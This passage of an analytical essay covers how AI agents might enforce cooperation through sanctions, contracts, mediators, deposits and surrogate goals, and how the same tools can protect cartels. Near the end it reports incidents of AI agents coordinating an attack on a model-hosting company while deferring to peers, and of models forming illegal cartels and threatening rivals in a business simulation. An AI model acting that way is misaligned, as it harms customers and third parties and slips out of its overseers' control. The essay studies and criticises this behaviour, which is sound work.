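Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that people in a group may have less evidence about whether anyone still enforces its important rules if many artificial agents join and ignore its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway.

### Practice for agents that are still learning

Minor rules may also teach agents how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents to gather berries in a simulated landscape. One of 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 time steps, so an agent could hardly tell which berry had harmed it. In some populations, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour to the others, who could punish it with a beam. In other populations, eating one harmless kind of berry also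 caused this change.

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped agents avoid it. When the harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned punishment and compliance faster and more reliably, and they got better results in the middle stages of training. The second taboo gave them more practice at the same skill. Köster and colleagues kept this conclusion in the published version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

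But these agents profited from punishing. An agent lost 20 points for firing the beam and earned 35 for hitting one that had broken a taboo, a net gain of 15. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to collect a bounty, which is easier than learning to punish a cheat at a loss. The simulation also identified the offenders for them. A marketplace could pay bounties too, but its members might then try to provoke one another into offences, since they would gain from them.

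Language models might need less practice if they can pick up a group's rules from how its members react. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether they can, using 48 arbitrary rules such as minimum message lengths. The rules aren't in the model's instructions, so it has to infer them by interacting with a simulated community. The test measures how well a model learns the rules, so a model could do well on it and still be unwilling to enforce them.

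### Penalties that start small

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists *graduated sanctions* among the features shared by the arrangements that lasted. A first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences bring larger ones. In some Japanese villages, for example, guards could demand money and sake from people they caught breaking the rules of the common land.

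A small fine can hardly outweigh a large temptation, but Ostrom argues that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. An offender who is fined learns that somebody is watching, and is reassured that others would also be caught. A small fine also avoids harshly punishing people who broke a rule in an emergency. Small penalties also help the victim of salami tactics. If the victim gives up 0.5 to impose a fine, it has reason to respond to every theft of 1, as long as doing so recovers the loss or prevents the next theft.

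Ostrom's evidence comes from people who lived near each other, often for life, and could easily recognise one another. Under graduated sanctions, agents that can return under a new name would always be treated as first offenders and receive the mildest penalty. Graduated sanctions therefore need lasting identities even more than uniform sanctions do.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, had learning agents fine their partners in proportion to the offence. Each agent learns which of a partner's actions would reduce its own reward the most, and treats those as defections. In one version of the public goods game, an agent that contributed nothing received the full fine, one that contributed a tenth of its endowment received 79 per cent of the fine, and one that contributed a fifth received 70 per cent.

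In the basic game, five players have one token each, and the shared pot triples in value. A player that contributes its token gets 0.6 back and so loses 0.4. If the other four players each fine a free rider, contributing is the better choice when each fine exceeds 0.1, because the fines then total more than 0.4. In the experiments, the agents learned to cooperate fully at fines of 0.3 or more, even when punishing cost 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

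These agents punish at a loss because they follow a formula. The formula also lowers the chance of punishment when earlier punishments have not reduced a partner's defections. This avoids losses from useless punishments, but it rewards partners who keep cheating. Under the formula, after about ten periods of uninterrupted cheating, the chance that the next offence brings a fine falls to roughly one in ten. Ostrom's communities instead treated persistent offenders more harshly.

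When the agents trained with one another, removing this adjustment barely changed their rewards. They had learned to avoid punishment, so there was little left to adjust. Because the sanctions worked, they again went largely unused, and a newcomer would see only cooperation. To address this, a market's operator could occasionally commit small violations itself, as inspectors make test purchases in shops, then publish how members responded and refund any fines. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI agents, and Tang and colleagues tested their method only in simple simulated games.

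### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also change the game so that they no longer gain by cheating. One way is deterrence by denial. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* describes this as a controller stopping forbidden actions, rather than agents rewarding or penalising one another.

A binding contract is another way. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 instead of 5, while cooperating yields 3. If the partner defects, cooperating still yields 3, because the partner pays the 3, while defecting yields 1. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, even if they meet only once.

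A mediator can get the same result without payments. Each player may let the mediator choose its move, and both know the mediator's plan in advance. If both accept, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one accepts, it defects for that player. If one player accepts, the other gets 3 by accepting too and at most 1 by refusing.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements with repetition and reputation. It tested six language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that reward defecting. The researchers told the models to maximise their own points and tried every combination of models. In the table, 0 per cent is what the players would earn if all defected, and 100 per cent is what they would earn if all cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which the more successful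 models became more common.

| Arrangement | All combinations of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting, no safeguards | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated meetings with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| New partners each round, with their own records | 32% | Not measured |
| New partners each round, with records of their earlier partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

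In a single meeting without safeguards, players that care only about their own points should defect. In theory, each of the other five arrangements can sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium, so the large differences between them come from how the models behaved. The models did worst when partners changed, which is the usual situation after release. When records were available, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and seeing more of a partner's history did not help them.

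Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough. Every model proposed a contract, the group voted, and each player decided whether to accept the winning one. But an agent can avoid being cheated and still accept a contract that gives it a smaller share of the gains than others get. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice.

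The selection results show which of the six models would spread if users switched to the more successful ones, but not how the arrangements would hold up against an agent built to exploit them. Tewolde and colleagues leave that question for later work.

### Is an outside enforcer another untested threat?

In these experiments, the software always made the payments that a contract required. In practice, somebody has to establish what happened and collect the money. If the enforcer collects with probability e, a penalty of t deters cheating in the prisoner's dilemma only if

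et > 2.

Raising the penalty from 3 to 20 lowers the success rate the enforcer needs from more than two thirds to one in ten. But a harsh penalty does more harm when it falls on an innocent agent, and an enforcer may be reluctant to impose it. The European Union's threat of fines for excessive deficits failed for a similar reason.

An outside enforcer can also be an untested threat, because if everyone keeps a contract for fear of a court, the court never hears a case about it. But a court or a marketplace usually deals with many other disputes, so agents can judge it by its record even if they have never needed it. Enforcing rules is also its job, so it doesn't have to give up a valuable partner to punish a cheat, as a victim often must. A new enforcer has no such record, though, and a marketplace that earns commission from an offender has a reason to be lenient.

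Deposits make enforcement easier because the enforcer already holds the money. They also help deter an agent from cheating once and returning under a new name, since each new name requires a new deposit. If the enforcer recognises 90 per cent of violations, a deposit has to exceed 2.2 to deter a gain of 2. An agent that posts a deposit for each of 200 partners would have more than 440 tied up. The deposit must also be large enough to deter cheating for the largest gain available. Otherwise an agent can behave well in small dealings, then cheat in a large one and forfeit its deposit.

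Software can release or seize a deposit automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to carry out the threat. The software still needs reliable information about who cheated. If victims receive the seized deposits, some agents will make false accusations.

### Making a carried-out threat less harmful

If agents can't remove every threat, they may be able to reduce the harm done when one is carried out. A *surrogate goal* is an extra aim that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten that aim instead of something the owner values. Tobias Baumann developed the idea in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018).

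Suppose an aggressor demands 4 units from an agent and threatens to do 10 units of damage if it refuses, and the agent refuses 30 per cent of the time. The expected loss to the agent's owner is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8. Suppose the owner then makes the agent care as much about keeping a worthless digital token as about avoiding the damage. If the aggressor threatens to delete the token instead, and the agent gives in as often as before, the owner's expected loss falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The aggressor still receives 4 units in 70 per cent of cases, so it has no reason to prefer the damaging threat.

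*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) generalizes this idea. It considers owners who let representatives play a game for them and can agree to change the representatives' instructions. A change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it guarantees, without anyone estimating how likely the representatives are to reach each outcome, that no owner does worse than under the original instructions. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the representatives play, for example that they treat two games with the same structure in the same way.

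The token works only if the agent responds to the new threat exactly as it would have to the old one. If it gives in more often, its owner has to meet the aggressor's demands more often. If it gives in less often, the aggressor will go back to threatening real damage. Aggressors may also make more threats if they are blamed less for harmless ones.

Surrogate goals are harder to use against cheating. A victim could punish a cheat by deleting its token, which would spare both sides the waste of permanent defection. But the cheat's owner would lose nothing, so it would prefer an agent that ignored the token. Before relying on such a punishment, the victim would have to verify that its partner had the surrogate goal, which is as hard as verifying any other commitment.

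### The same tools can protect a cartel

Punishment can also hold together groups that ought to break up, such as sellers who avoid undercutting one another. Customers benefit from undercutting, so punishing it more reliably would harm them. Tang and colleagues' method would probably make this worse in a market, because their agents treat whatever most reduces their own reward as a defection, and for a seller that could be a competitor's lower price.

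*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* describes a training method called CURB that removes retaliation. CURB compares how an agent behaves after its rival defects with how it behaves after its rival cooperates. If the agent charges a low price 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 10 per cent in the second, and a high price otherwise, the difference is 0.7. CURB multiplies this difference by a chosen factor and subtracts the result from the agent's reward. Every 100 steps, it also adds five invented experiences in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate.

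In the two-seller pricing game, CURB reduced the collusion index from 0.88 to below 0.003. A seller trained with the penalty alone did not respond when the researchers forced its rival to cut its price, but the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. The invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. The researchers added them in part because two sellers that ignore each other may still both settle on a high price.

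The accompanying proof offers less assurance than these results suggest. It covers only two agents and only collusion that rests on punishment. It also requires a factor at least as large as the gap between the best and worst payoffs in a single period. In this market that gap is about one monopoly profit. The largest factor tested was half that, so the proof does not explain why the experiments succeeded.

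An agent that never responds to defection is also defenceless. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must either cooperate with cheats or defect against everybody. CURB's designers can limit this weakness because they choose which actions count as defections. For example, they could train a seller to ignore price cuts but still refuse to deal with suppliers that fail to deliver. The published experiments don't show whether an agent would treat these two cases differently.

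Anderson describes the same difficulty in recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing so. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more inclined to defer to others. Anderson's account does not suggest that fear of punishment held the group together, but the group would presumably have been harder to break up if its members had been ready to punish any agent that withdrew or raised the alarm.

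Training agents to resist exploitation may also teach them to exploit others. Anderson reports that Claude models in Vending Bench Arena formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to make the models resist hostile agents and partly to training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training of Claude Opus 4.8, but since they were removed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

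### Who should decide?

Agents and their owners are poor judges of whether their cooperation deserves protection when it harms other people. Two sellers would both vote for a contract that fined either of them for cutting prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own arrangements could support such collusion, since only the participants vote.

If everyone affected takes part, the participants can reasonably decide for themselves, as when a buyer and a supplier agree on a deposit against late delivery. If outsiders may lose, a body that answers to them should decide. Competition authorities and courts already do this for prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* cites the case of RealPage, a company the US government sued in 2024 over claims that its software let landlords raise rents in step. Marketplace operators and AI developers would have to put such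 decisions into practice, but they should not have the final say because both may profit from the cooperation.

This is a strong argument for moving from private retaliation to enforceable contracts. A learned habit of punishing price cuts works without anyone's approval, and outsiders may not know it exists. Outsiders can read a contract's terms, and a court can refuse to enforce them. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, which is why cartels have had to rely on threats. Software that enforces every contract automatically would remove this protection unless somebody could stop it.
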